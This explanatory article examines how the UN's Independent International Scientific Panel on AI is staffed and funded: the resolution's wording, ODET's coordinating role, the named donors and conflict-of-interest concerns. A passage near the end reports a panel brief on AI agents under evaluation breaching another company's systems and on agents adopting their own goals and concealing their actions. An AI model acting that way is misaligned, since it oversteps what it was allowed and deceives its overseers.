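# Secretariat and funding of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI

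## What the founding resolution says about staff and money

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who review existing research for the United Nations on the opportunities, risks and impacts of artificial intelligence. The UN General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), and appointed its members in February 2026 for three years. The members come from universities, companies and civil society and serve in a personal capacity. The UN's *Open Call for Candidates* describes the role as "a non-remunerated position". More than 2,600 people applied, according to the UN's *FAQ* on the panel. Each year the panel writes a summary report, which may inform policy but may not prescribe it. It presents the report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance,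 a UN meeting of governments and other interested groups set up by the same resolution. The first, a Preliminary Report, came out on 1 July 2026.

The panel's forty members are unpaid and have jobs elsewhere, so they need help to produce a report every year. This includes arranging meetings, gathering literature, editing drafts and buying plane tickets. The General Assembly addressed this support in paragraphs 10 and 11 of the resolution and attached no budget to either.

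### How the UN pays for things

Member states fund the UN's core budget, called the regular budget, through assessed contributions. Each state owes a fixed share of a total that the Assembly sets. The think tank IISD, which follows UN negotiations, put the total at $3.72 billion for 2025 and reported that states agreed on $3.45 billion for 2026.

New work does not enter this budget automatically. Before the Assembly adopts a resolution that would cost money, an official of the UN Secretariat, the organisation's permanent administration, reads out a cost estimate. The Secretary-General may then submit "revised estimates", which a committee of budget experts reviews post by post. Member states then decide the amount in the Fifth Committee, the Assembly's finance committee.

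The panel's parent agreement went through this process. In September 2024 the Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, a wide-ranging reform agreement. In its annex, the Global Digital Compact, states first decided to establish the panel. The UN budget experts' report *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024) shows that the Secretary-General asked for $8.474 million to carry out the whole package in 2025, including $3.29 million for the Compact. States approved $2.9 million, as IISD reported. So even the ordinary route to new money had recently produced about a third of what the Secretary-General wanted.

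The other source is voluntary contributions, which a government, foundation or company chooses to give on top of any assessed share. UN mediation work received about $3.25 million this way in 2024. Contributions can also come in kind, as staff, premises or services. Sierra Leone, for example, gives rent-free offices to the court that handles the remaining business of its war crimes tribunal. A donor can also earmark a contribution for one named purpose, such as the travel of experts from Africa, and the recipient may not spend it on anything else.

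Voluntary contributions can decline. In the UN General Assembly's *Special subjects relating to the proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025), member states expressed concern at the "steady decline" in voluntary funding for the Cambodian war crimes tribunal and authorized the Secretary-General to commit up to $1.86 million from the regular budget to cover the 2026 shortfall. They authorized a similar commitment of up to $2.77 million for the Sierra Leone court. Resolution 79/325 includes no such provision for the panel, although it doesn't prevent the Assembly from approving one later.

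### Paragraph 10: staff

In paragraph 10, the Assembly "requests the Secretary-General to facilitate" support for the panel and the Dialogue. The Secretary-General therefore has to arrange some support, but the Assembly did not specify the number of staff, their seniority or a starting date. The word "appropriate" before "Secretariat support" leaves the amount to the Secretary-General's judgement.

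The resolution then adds the phrase that matters most for money, "within existing resources and mandates". In UN usage, a task "within existing resources" gets no new money from the regular budget. The budget experts' report on the Pact gives an example. The Secretary-General wanted a new political officer for the division that covers the Middle East. The UN committee counted the division's 35 existing posts and positions, concluded that those people could do the work within existing resources, and advised states to refuse the new post. For the panel, the phrase means that its helpers must draw salaries from some other budget line or from donors, and that many will presumably have other duties too.

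The word "mandates" sets a second limit. A UN body's mandate is the set of tasks that its member states have given it, and the Assembly gave existing bodies no new mandate here. An agency that already works on AI can lend people to the panel under its existing mandate, but doing so gives it no authority over the panel.

Paragraph 10 requires the Secretary-General to look for staff within "United Nations system-wide capacities", including those of the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, through which UN bodies coordinate their work on AI. The UN system extends well beyond the Secretariat to specialised agencies such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the UN Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO), which have their own budgets and governing bodies. The Secretary-General can ask these agencies for staff but cannot order them to send any, and paragraph 10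 does not require anyone to provide them.

The Assembly also did not name a host office. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), part of the UN Secretariat, now coordinates the panel's staff, but a future Secretary-General could move that job to another office without a change to the resolution.

### Paragraph 11: money

In paragraph 11, the Assembly "encourages" contributions from those "in a position to do so", so no government or other donor is required to give. The list of possible donors is broad: states, the private sector, financial institutions, foundations and "other donors".

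The resolution sets no ceiling on private money, no limit on the share that one donor may provide, and no bar on gifts from the companies whose AI systems the panel assesses. Its rules for members are much stricter. Candidates had to disclose all conflicts of interest, members must go on disclosing them after appointment, and no more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. The resolution has nothing comparable for donors. This is odd, given that Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, complained in ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* that "concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests" largely dictate the speed and direction of AI. Companies and governments hold those interests, and they are also the first two groups the Assembly invited to pay.

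Gifts may support the "effective functioning" of the panel and the Dialogue, a phrase broad enough to cover salaries, translation or room hire. But the Assembly set no rule for dividing money between the two, so a government that cares mainly about the yearly Dialogue can earmark its whole gift for that.

Paragraph 11 singles out only one use, travel support for "representatives and stakeholders of developing countries". This wording fits the Dialogue better than the panel, whose members represent only themselves.

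Last, the contributions are to be ones "that are made public in the interest of full transparency". This is the closest the paragraph comes to a firm rule, but the Assembly did not say who must publish, where or how soon, or whether the amount and purpose must appear next to the donor's name. It also left open whether a lent employee counts as a contribution for this purpose. A web page with only a list of donors' names would arguably comply.

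### How the wording changed

The idea of a panel came from the High-level Advisory Body on AI, an expert group that the Secretary-General convened in 2023. Its 2024 final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, proposed both a scientific panel and a global dialogue. The Advisory Body is a limited precedent for staffing because it was temporary and needed support only until it had delivered its advice. The UN describes the panel as a standing mechanism, so it needs staff every year.

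Negotiations on the resolution ran from January to August 2025 under two ambassadors, Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and Héctor José Gómez Hernández of Spain. The table shows how the two paragraphs changed.

| Text | Staff | Voluntary contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February | "a secretariat located within the UN, in coordination with UN agencies" | No mention |
| Zero draft, 19 March | "operationalize a Secretariat to provide the necessary support", with ODET, ITU and UNESCO named | From states, "international donors", the private sector, foundations and others; help for "representatives of developing countries" |
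| Revision 2, 4 June | "facilitate, within existing resources and mandate, appropriate Secretariat support"; the three names gone | "international donors" gone; "and stakeholders" and "by offering travel support" added |
| Revision 3, 24 June | "including those from the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI" added | "that are made public in the interest of full transparency" added |
| Revision 4, 17 July | Same as revision 3 | Same as revision 3 |
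| Final text, 26 August | "mandate" becomes "mandates" | Same in substance |

At first, the negotiators had an actual secretariat in mind. The UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), a summary of early consultations, placed one inside the UN but did not mention funding. The zero draft, the first full text, then called for the Secretary-General to make a secretariat operational, drawing on three listed bodies. It already contained the appeal for donations, including private money.

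That appeal drew little comment from business. The International Chamber of Commerce, a global business federation, went through the zero draft paragraph by paragraph but left the comment column blank beside both the secretariat and the donations (ICC, 2025). Hosein Badran, writing on an ICANN mailing list for people who follow internet governance, pointed out that a new forum for the Dialogue would need new, dedicated funding and that it was not clear where this would come from.

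*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), an Oxford Martin School white paper from the same weeks, proposed neither a central secretariat nor a source of funds. It recommended a demanding schedule, with an expert committee meeting monthly and four working groups that would each meet every two weeks and report twice a year. Its only provision on money was that a council of 40 member states would approve the budget "if applicable".

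Morse and colleagues proposed drawing on the support of outside organisations by making one the vice-chair of each working group. ITU, UNESCO and the UN Development Programme were candidates for three of the groups, and the UK's AISI, a government institute for AI safety, for the fourth. They reasoned that experts may leave after a short time, while an institution learns from one report to the next, as the British institute had done with the first *International AI Safety Report*. This is a good argument for any panel whose members serve short terms. But the plan would also have given a national government's institute a leading position inside a UN scientific body, and it still depended on organisations covering their own costs. The Assembly adopted neither the council nor the vice-chairs.

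The second revision, which the UN issued on 4 June, made the decisive changes. It replaced "operationalize a Secretariat" with "facilitate" support and "necessary" with "appropriate", added the phrase "within existing resources and mandate", and removed the names of three bodies. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, a comparison from a civil-society project on digital policy, lists that removal among the differences from the first revision of 15 May, so the earlier text apparently still named them. Delegations had discussed the first revision on three days in late May, according to the timeline in the UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue*.

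CADE interpreted the deletion as a way to allow more flexible implementation. That is a fair reading of the missing names, but it explains the limit on resources less well, since a ban on new money gives the Secretary-General less flexibility.

The public record of the talks does not show who asked for these changes. In the letter accompanying the second revision, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) attributed the text to edits from member states and to "bridging proposals" on points where delegations diverged, but they did not name any state. The most heated dispute was over a plan for the talks to lead to a further Assembly resolution on AI governance, which proved contentious according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel*. The G77, the main bloc of developing countries, also had other priorities. Its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China*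 (2025) listed capacity-building, a say in nominations, a clear outcome for the Dialogue and continuity, but did not mention the secretariat's funding.

The third revision, dated 24 June, restored a little of what the second had cut. It mentioned the Inter-Agency Working Group, a weaker reference than naming three offices, and added a requirement to disclose funding publicly. The drafts had listed private donors since March, so for three months they invited private money without requiring its disclosure.

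Both paragraphs stayed the same in the fourth revision from the UN. On 17 July, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) put that text under a silence procedure, meaning it would count as agreed unless a delegation objected before 1 p.m. the next day. The Dialogue's outcome changed once more before August. On staff and money, the only visible difference in the final text is the plural "mandates", which suits an arrangement where several bodies each lend people under their own rules.

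### The cost estimate at adoption

Just before the Assembly adopted the resolution, a UN Secretariat official read out the customary cost estimate, which is recorded in the automatic transcript of the meeting, the UN's *General Assembly* (2025). Some of the new activities would cost $12,800 in 2025 and between $60,000 and $100,000 a year from 2026. The top of that range would pay for about half of one of the 22 posts that the Secretary-General had requested for political work under the Pact, which would have cost about $206,000 each in 2026.

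The figure is low largely because it excludes travel and daily allowances for panel members, which the official assumed donors would fund under paragraph 11. It also excludes further costs of the panel's reports and meetings, because nobody yet knew where, when or how often the panel would meet. The official added that the Secretariat might still ask for more regular-budget money for 2026 after considering paragraph 10, so "within existing resources" did not entirely rule out additional funding. But the statement ended with a warning that the UN's ability to carry out the resolution would depend on available cash, "including through voluntary contributions".

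The British delegate was the only speaker to address the panel's cost, calling it regrettable that states could not have "full clarity" on it and asking that costs be contained as the details took shape. Iran's delegate complained that the final text left out the dedicated fellowships the Group of 77 had requested to help developing countries take part in AI governance. Paragraph 11 instead offers those countries travel support for as long as a donor is willing to fund it.

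## Who staffs the secretariat and whom they answer to

The General Assembly let the Secretary-General choose who would support the panel. In February 2026, at the *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, António Guterres announced that ODET, ITU and UNESCO would each provide staff. Amandeep Gill, an Under-Secretary-General who heads ODET and serves as Guterres's Special Envoy on technology, would coordinate them. Negotiators had removed the names of these three bodies from the draft resolution eight months earlier, but the final text did not rule them out.

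The three had already worked together to review the more than 2,600 candidates before Guterres proposed his 40, the Associated Press reported in *UN approves science panel on AI impact* (2026). This was probably their largest influence on the panel so far, since the selection determined which specialities and opinions it includes. The United States complained of "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel, though its larger objection was that the UN should not be involved in AI governance. The complaint about selection has some merit, because the UN's FAQ lists the criteria, among them expertise, a mix of disciplines and a balance of regions and genders, but does not explain how the reviewers weighed them.

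Two checks limited the reviewers' power. The Assembly had to approve the list, which it did by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The UN had also barred UN system employees from applying, so no reviewer could give a colleague a seat on the panel.

### ODET and its own agenda

UN ODET's *Key milestones* traces the office's work back to 2018, when the Secretary-General convened a panel on digital cooperation. An Envoy on Technology later had an office for the subject. States asked for the change that turned this office into ODET in paragraph 72 of the Global Digital Compact, according to CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established*. The Assembly agreed on 24 December 2024, and ODET opened on 1 January 2025 with what UN ODET's *A new UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies* (2025) called a "strengthened mandate". The AI panel and ODET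 therefore both come out of the Compact, and helping to carry out the Compact's decisions on AI was a key task for ODET from the start.

Some people doubted that the UN needed such an office. *Digital governance needs the IGF*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, argued that the Internet Governance Forum, an older UN meeting open to companies and civil society, was needed more.

UN ODET, which has offices in New York, Geneva and Valencia, describes five tasks: advising UN leaders on new technologies, drawing on its own policy research; advocating for digital cooperation; running policy dialogues on subjects such as data and AI governance; coordinating the digital work of other UN bodies; and supporting the follow-up to the Compact. UN ODET's *Global Cooperation on AI Governance* divides the office's AI work into science, policy and capacity. It places the panel under science, the Global Dialogue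 under policy, and the Secretary-General's reports on helping developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure under capacity. ODET also anchors a laboratory in Valencia that helps governments and others put AI governance into practice.

An office with this agenda has a stake in what the panel finds. A conclusion that the risks of AI were small, or that national regulators had them under control, would weaken the case for international cooperation and part of the case for ODET. Many bodies that support research in their own field have a similar interest, and there is no public evidence that ODET has acted on its own. But the interest is a reason to look closely at which jobs its staff do.

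### The 21 people on the list

On the last page of the Preliminary Report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists 21 people as its secretariat.

| Function | Number | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 1 | Amandeep Gill, head of ODET |
| Coordination and support | 3 | ODET |
| Fundraising and logistics | 2 | ODET |
| Communications | 3 | ODET |
| Editing and drafting | 3 | United Nations University |
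| Rapporteurs | 9 | UNESCO (3), ITU (2), UN human rights office (2), UN Industrial Development Organization (1), UN Department of Peace Operations (1) |

Guterres had promised staff from three bodies, but the list has staff from seven. ODET supplies nine people, counting Gill, while ITU and UNESCO together supply five, all rapporteurs. ODET staff do all the coordination, fundraising and communications, but none of them is a drafter or a rapporteur. The people whose job titles put them closest to the text come from the other six bodies, including the United Nations University, the UN's research and teaching institution. ODET, the office with the clearest stake in the findings, is therefore at some distance from the writing, whether or not anyone planned it.

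The Department of Peace Operations is a slightly surprising choice because it runs the UN's peacekeeping missions, while the panel may only study non-military AI. The panel gave no reason for the choice.

It also didn't define what rapporteurs do. In UN meetings, a rapporteur usually records the discussion and writes it up for the participants. If the nine did this for the panel, they had a lot to record, because the members held over 60 virtual meetings and a three-day meeting in person within about three months. Someone who summarizes a meeting also has some say in which points are included. Without a job description, outsiders can't tell whether the rapporteurs took notes, suggested text or collected literature.

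The list also doesn't give hours, grades or starting dates. If many of the 21 kept their regular jobs, as the limit to existing resources suggests, they may amount to far fewer than 21 full-time posts. But the list leaves out some helpers that the panel credits separately, including the UN departments for conference management and for global communications, and the UN's mapping service.

The secretariat looked much the same in September 2026, when the panel published its first thematic brief, a short report on a single issue. It covered an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), again named Gill and ODET as coordinators and mentioned members from ITU and UNESCO. Its two media contacts were both listed in July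 as ODET communications staff. The release did not name the drafters or rapporteurs, so they may have changed. The panel published a second brief in November, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026).

### Reporting lines

In a footnote to the staff list, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI sets out the arrangement's most specific safeguard. The three drafters from the United Nations University report to the panel on the content and language of what they write, and to their university on administrative matters, which would normally include contracts and leave. As part of the secretariat, they must also keep to its timelines, meet its coordination requirements and share the content they produce.

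An ODET official who dislikes a sentence about the weakness of existing AI rules can't order a drafter to change it, because only the panel decides on content. Nor can the official threaten the drafter's contract if the university manages it. But the official may well see the sentence before publication, because the drafters share their work, and the footnote doesn't limit comments. Drafts are shared for ordinary reasons, since somebody has to translate, lay out and publish them, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page offers the executive summary in six languages. A suggestion from the office that coordinates the panel's meetings could still influence a drafter on a tight deadline.

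The footnote does not cover the nine rapporteurs. They come from organisations with their own AI programmes or policies, and presumably still answer to their usual managers.

The UN gives only a general assurance about the secretariat as a whole. It calls the secretariat's role "enabling" and describes it as logistical, administrative and "other substantive support as requested by the Panel". It says that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the findings are not subject to UN review or approval. The Preliminary Report likewise states that the panel had full discretion over the content. This gives the panel more freedom than the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN-backed body that assesses climate research, where governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The assurance is weaker on "substantive support", which goes well beyond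 logistics. The condition that the panel must request this support protects members only if they notice when staff provide help that nobody requested. The assurance also includes no procedure for a member who thinks that staff have overstepped.

The panel's members have some legal protection as UN "experts on mission", a status for people who carry out work for the UN without joining its staff. Each has promised not to seek or accept instructions about their duties from any government or other source, and UN regulations also cover their conduct and accountability. The promise helps if a government tries to instruct one of its nationals on the panel. It does less against influence from a secretariat, which would more likely come through a draft agenda, a list of people to consult or a proposed deadline, because a member can go along with any of these without accepting an instruction.

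Gill has also commented publicly on the findings. The UN press release for the Preliminary Report quotes him on the workers and countries that AI could leave behind, realities he called "independently verified". Unequal access to technology is also central to ODET's mission. By contrast, the central warning on the panel's website is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. The report covers both subjects, so Gill did not distort it, but he chose the part closest to his office's work, which makes it harder for readers to tell the panel from ODET. At least one UN website already confuses the two. *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, an entry in the UN Innovation Network's library, lists the panel's second brief under ODET.

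### Why states did not want ODET alone

Tony Oweke, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, previously represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), Oweke gives a reason for the wording on staff that the official documents leave out. Several UN bodies have mandates on digital matters and AI that often clash, and shrinking donor contributions give them a reason to compete. Oweke says they fight over mandates, lobby governments to strengthen their own at the expense of others, and give advice based on self-serving readings of the rules.

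Governments therefore wanted the UN to give the panel administrative and logistical help and to stay out of its procedures and the content of its reports. Oweke writes that they were also unwilling to leave the secretariat to ODET and turned to the wider group of UN bodies that work on AI.

This helps explain why negotiators added the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI to the text in June 2025. ITU's *UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI* lists more than 50 UN bodies as members. It explains the earlier deletion less well, because the first full draft had listed ITU and UNESCO next to ODET, and a state that feared leaving the job to ODET alone would have had good reason to keep them. Perhaps some delegations did not want to give any of the three a permanent claim to the job. Oweke names no states and gives no specific example of infighting, and he had represented one side in UN talks on AI. He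 wrote in June 2026, before the panel published its staff list.

That list shows that the states partly got their wish. ODET does not run the secretariat alone, and more than half of the people listed come from elsewhere. Its rivals ITU and UNESCO jointly serve as the secretariat of the Inter-Agency Working Group, and ITU coordinated preparations for the first Global Dialogue, according to an article on eTrade for all. This division of work makes it harder for any single UN body to treat the whole process as its own, but it also leaves the panel dependent on what Oweke calls a fragmented UN system.

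In other respects, ODET got much of what states had reportedly hoped to withhold. Its head coordinates the secretariat and its staff handle the panel's fundraising, even though Oweke's worry arose from competition for donor money. Oweke says governments intended the secretariat's role to be administrative and logistical, but it also provides substantive support and has three drafters.

The panel's inexperience adds to ODET's influence. States set the IPCC's rules of procedure, but resolution 79/325 left the co-chairs and vice-chairs to work out the panel's. Oweke points out that most of the 40 members don't know UN politics or procedure and meet mainly online. Such members will ask the staff how things are usually done, and the answer can settle a question before the panel discusses it.

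The division of work could change soon because it rests on a decision by Guterres, who is stepping down after ten years (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*).

### The call for a firewall

A week after the Preliminary Report came out, five researchers at the AI Policy Lab of Umeå University in Sweden called for "a clear firewall" between the panel's scientific work and its secretariat (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*). They objected that the secretariat sits within ODET, "a body with its own policy mandate", and argued that disclosure shows influence but only structural separation limits it. They addressed the demand to member states and the UN Secretariat, since the panel can't reorganise the UN by itself. Virginia Dignum, one of the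 five, had served on the High-level Advisory Body that proposed the panel.

They describe ODET's mandate accurately, but are less accurate in placing the whole secretariat inside ODET. They also do not discuss the drafters' separate reporting line, which already provides part of what they ask for. The three drafters take direction on content from the panel and report administratively to people outside ODET. If a firewall means that ODET may not tell the drafters what to write, the panel formally has one.

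The panel is not independent if independence means that the secretariat has no way to influence the text. The drafters share their work with the secretariat, and the panel has not published what the secretariat may do with it. The rapporteurs have no separate reporting line. The rule appears in a footnote to one report, so the UN could change it without going back to the General Assembly.

The critics' other complaints give little sign that UN bodies steered the first report. Tucker and colleagues objected that it concentrates on frontier AI and catastrophic risk, priorities they trace to the research agendas of some prominent members. They also objected that it fails to build on rules already in operation, such as UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. UNESCO had three rapporteurs on the staff, more than any other body. If they had been promoting their employer's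 work, the report would probably have made more use of the Recommendation. This is weak evidence, because UN bodies could also have influenced what the report left out, but it suggests that the members set the priorities themselves.

A complete firewall would also have drawbacks. The panel needs people who know how to get a document through UN translation and publication on time, and they can't do that without seeing it. A more modest rule would give the rapporteurs the same reporting line as the drafters and require the secretariat to put any comments on substance in writing for all 40 members to read. The panel could write most of this into its own rules of procedure, though the rapporteurs' employers would have to agree to the new reporting line.

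## Where the money comes from and whether donors could sway the panel

When António Guterres presented his 40 candidates to the press in February 2026, Sherwin Bryce-Pease of South African Broadcasting read out paragraph 10 and said there were no "existing resources". People at the UN were talking about running out of money in July, the month of the first Global Dialogue, and Bryce-Pease asked how a system without money would support the panel.

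Guterres replied that there would be "a lot of possibilities of finding funding for this purpose" because it was of global interest. He also expected member states to pay their dues and to change the UN's financial rules. When the reporter asked why he thought the United States would pay, he said that "obligations are obligations" and that it was not a question of confidence.

### The regular budget in 2026

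The UN ended 2025 with a record $1.6 billion in unpaid contributions, and total arrears, including those for peacekeeping and two tribunals, exceeded $6.5 billion, according to Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026). Navarro's *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026) reports that in autumn 2025 the Secretariat borrowed $250 million from a reserve fund to cover one month's payroll, then drew on a special account and on money from closed tribunals. On 1 January 2026 the Secretariat abolished about 2,900 posts. By October the cuts had reached 3,116 regular-budget posts, and Guterres proposed cutting the 2027 budget by another $40.8 million, or 1.2 percent, according to Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026).

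An old accounting rule made the shortage worse by requiring the UN to credit unspent money back to member states even when they had never paid it in. On 30 June 2026 the Assembly agreed to a four-year trial in which the UN returns unspent money only if it has the cash. Guterres had predicted such a change in February.

The UN was still in a cash emergency on 1 July, the day the panel published its Preliminary Report. The UN's finance chief, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said that day that the organisation had no cash beyond August. He intended to keep September's meeting of world leaders going by "scrounging around and stopping other payments", according to The Hitavada's *‘UN risks going broke by Aug end’* (2026).

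The meeting went ahead. In September the United States paid $827 million, including $725 million for the regular budget, and by early October China had paid its regular-budget dues in full. Later that month India's delegate said that regular-budget arrears were $1.46 billion, down from $1.87 billion a year earlier, and that a single member state owed more than 90 percent of them, according to PTI's *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (2026). He did not name the state, but Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026) reports that the United States owed $1.31 billion to the regular budget at the end of September.

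Even if every member state had paid in full, the panel would have no budget, because the Assembly never voted it one. The American payment to the regular budget in September would cover the upper end of the cost estimate read out at adoption, $100,000 a year, more than 7,000 times over, although that estimate left out travel and much else. The cash crisis affects the panel mainly through the offices that lend it staff, because the "existing resources" the Assembly specified now include fewer people than they did then.

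ODET is the most important office to examine for donor influence, since it supplies nine of the 21 people on the staff list. The list names each person's employer but doesn't show how many of the nine are paid from assessed contributions and how many from gifts. The difference matters because a hiring freeze would affect posts in the regular budget, and donor-funded posts last only as long as the donor keeps paying.

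### The American vote and the American debt

The United States, which has the largest unpaid bill, also opposes the panel. It voted against the panel's membership in February 2026, mainly because it rejects any UN role in governing AI. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, still sit on the panel in their personal capacity.

The shortage stems from US disputes with the UN as a whole, not from the vote. Washington's regular-budget debt in July came from previous years, and part of its peacekeeping debt goes back to 1994, when Congress capped the American share at 25 percent, below what the UN now charges. Legis1 reports that the Trump administration is withdrawing from more than 30 UN bodies, and *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes* (Amiri and Lee, 2026) reports that it has demanded sweeping reforms in exchange for continued support. Negotiators had also put the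 phrase "within existing resources" into the draft resolution in June 2025, eight months before the vote.

The American position probably does affect voluntary contributions. The United States is one of the richest potential donors, but its government thinks the UN should stay out of AI governance, so it is unlikely to contribute.

### Four named donors

On the last page of the Preliminary Report, the secretariat thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for "financial and in-kind contributions". The Omidyar Network is a philanthropic organisation founded by Pierre Omidyar, who made his fortune with eBay. The secretariat says the panel could not have carried out its responsibilities without these donors. That may be partly politeness, but the cost estimate did rely on donors to pay for members' travel.

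The acknowledgement contains no amounts, dates or conditions, and it doesn't separate money from help in kind. It also doesn't show whether a gift was for the panel alone or for the Dialogue too. Paragraph 11 arguably doesn't require any of these details.

The list of donors doesn't show how much each of the four gave, which affects how much the panel depends on any one of them. If they gave similar sums, the panel could lose any one of them and carry on with some cuts. If one gave nine-tenths of the money, that donor could end the panel's travel by declining to renew. The list dates from July 2026, so it doesn't include later gifts.

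Spanish support is not surprising, since Spain's ambassador co-led the negotiations on the resolution and ODET has an office in Valencia. Four of the panel's 40 members come from the donor countries, a modest share, with two from Germany and one each from Japan and Spain. The General Assembly appointed them, but without dates for the gifts, outsiders can't tell whether the money came before or after the appointments. All 21 people on the staff list work for UN bodies, so the donors' in-kind support did not include lending any of them directly from a ministry or foundation. A donor could still have paid for someone's UN post.

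The panel's funding is separate from the proposed Global AI Fund, which *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration* discusses in Tech Policy Press. That fund would help countries pool resources to develop AI, and pledges to it would not finance the panel.

### How a donor could influence the panel

The worry about donors is justified only if they have a stake in what the panel says, their money could change what it studies or concludes, and publishing their names doesn't prevent this.

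These donors have a stake in AI. Germany, Japan and Spain regulate it and want their own companies to profit from it. The Omidyar Network has policy aims. Anamitra Deb, its managing director of responsible tech, co-wrote *Philanthropy’s Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, a paper that urges foundations to help build a new international body for AI. A foundation with that aim has an obvious reason to support a UN panel and may prefer findings that make international institutions look necessary. But almost any government or foundation willing to pay for a panel on AI will care about AI, so a stake alone can't disqualify a donor.

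It is harder to judge whether donors could use money to change the panel's work. Changing a finding would be difficult because a donor would have to win over 40 experts, any of whom could go to the press. The experts have promised to take no outside instructions and, by the panel's account, had full discretion over the text.

Donors could more easily affect which topics the panel studies. Suppose a donor offers to pay for a workshop on AI in schools, and nobody offers to pay for one on AI and wages. The panel still decides every sentence it writes, but by the end of the year it knows more about schools. This could happen without any instruction from the donor, who may not have wanted to influence anything. Fear of losing a gift could have a similar effect, since the panel needs money again for its next annual report, due before the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027. There is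 no public evidence that either has happened.

Governments can also press the panel without funding it. When the Assembly appointed the members, China urged them to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. China is not on the list of donors. It made its request in a public meeting, whereas the terms of the four gifts are not public.

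The first report gives a little evidence against steering by the European donors. Tucker and colleagues accuse it of neglecting existing rules, including the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Germany and Spain are both EU members, and if they wanted the panel to promote European rules, the report did little to help. Still, a donor might care about something else, and the panel's later work could turn out differently.

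That leaves only the donors' names, and Tucker and colleagues argue that "naming donors is not the same as managing their influence". They say that the missing details are not evidence of capture, meaning control of the panel by the interests it should assess, but that outsiders cannot check. They also find it awkward that a panel which warns about the concentration of AI power in a few rich countries and firms depends on three high-income governments and a fund built on technology wealth.

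They ask the UN to publish all funding, with amounts and conditions, and to replace earmarked national donations with ring-fenced or pooled contributions. In a pooled fund, donors pay into one account and the recipient decides how to spend it. This would solve the workshop problem, because no donor could pay for one topic and leave out another. It would do less to reduce dependence, because a donor who supplies most of a pool can still threaten to leave it. Some donors may also give less if they can't attach their names to a particular event. It isn't public whether the current gifts are earmarked, so the reform might change little. Publishing the amounts would cost almost nothing and would show how large the problem is.

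### The Omidyar Network and Anthropic

The most specific concern about a donor is that the Omidyar Network reportedly bought shares in Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The network announced the purchase in 2024, according to a notice the *Guardian* added to one of its series, which is quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative American news outlet. The claim is therefore third-hand here, though it originates with the investor. The notice did not give the size of the holding, and the network may no longer have owned the shares when it supported the panel.

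If it did, one of the panel's four donors had a financial interest in a company whose technology the panel assesses. That would be a conflict of interest in the ordinary sense, and the Preliminary Report should have disclosed it next to the donor's name.

It is less clear what such a donor would want from the panel. Alarming findings might lead to rules that cost Anthropic money, but they might also help the company if customers came to prefer developers with a reputation for caution or if strict rules kept smaller competitors out. The panel's September brief on the OpenAI incident shows why the donor's interest is hard to judge. A suspicious reader could see the choice of subject as a favour to Anthropic, because OpenAI is one of its main competitors. But the panel drew a much broader lesson from the incident, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and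 conceal what they do. That conclusion is unlikely to please shareholders in any leading developer.

On 25 September, four days after the brief, the British outlet Byline Times published *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, an investigation by the journalist Nafeez Ahmed (2026). It reported that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The report took the dispute beyond the complaint about missing paperwork in July. An acknowledged conflict means that somebody has a competing interest, but showing that the interest changed the panel's work would take further evidence, such as a dropped topic or a softened passage that the members could not explain on scientific grounds.

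The panel can also have ties to AI investors through its donors or its members. A donor may hold shares in an AI developer, or a panel member may work at an institute that depends on grants from an investor in one. Pooling donations to the panel would help limit the donor's influence, but not the influence an investor might have through a member's institute.

One small sign that Omidyar money and criticism can coexist is that Tucker and colleagues published their article in Tech Policy Press, which has received grants from the Omidyar Network. An editor's note below the article discloses the grants but doesn't give an amount either.

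### Members' own interests

Members bring outside interests to the panel that are unrelated to its funding. Joëlle Barral, the French member, is a senior director at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, according to Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026). Ukraine supported the panel but raised a possible conflict of interest involving the expert nominated by Russia.

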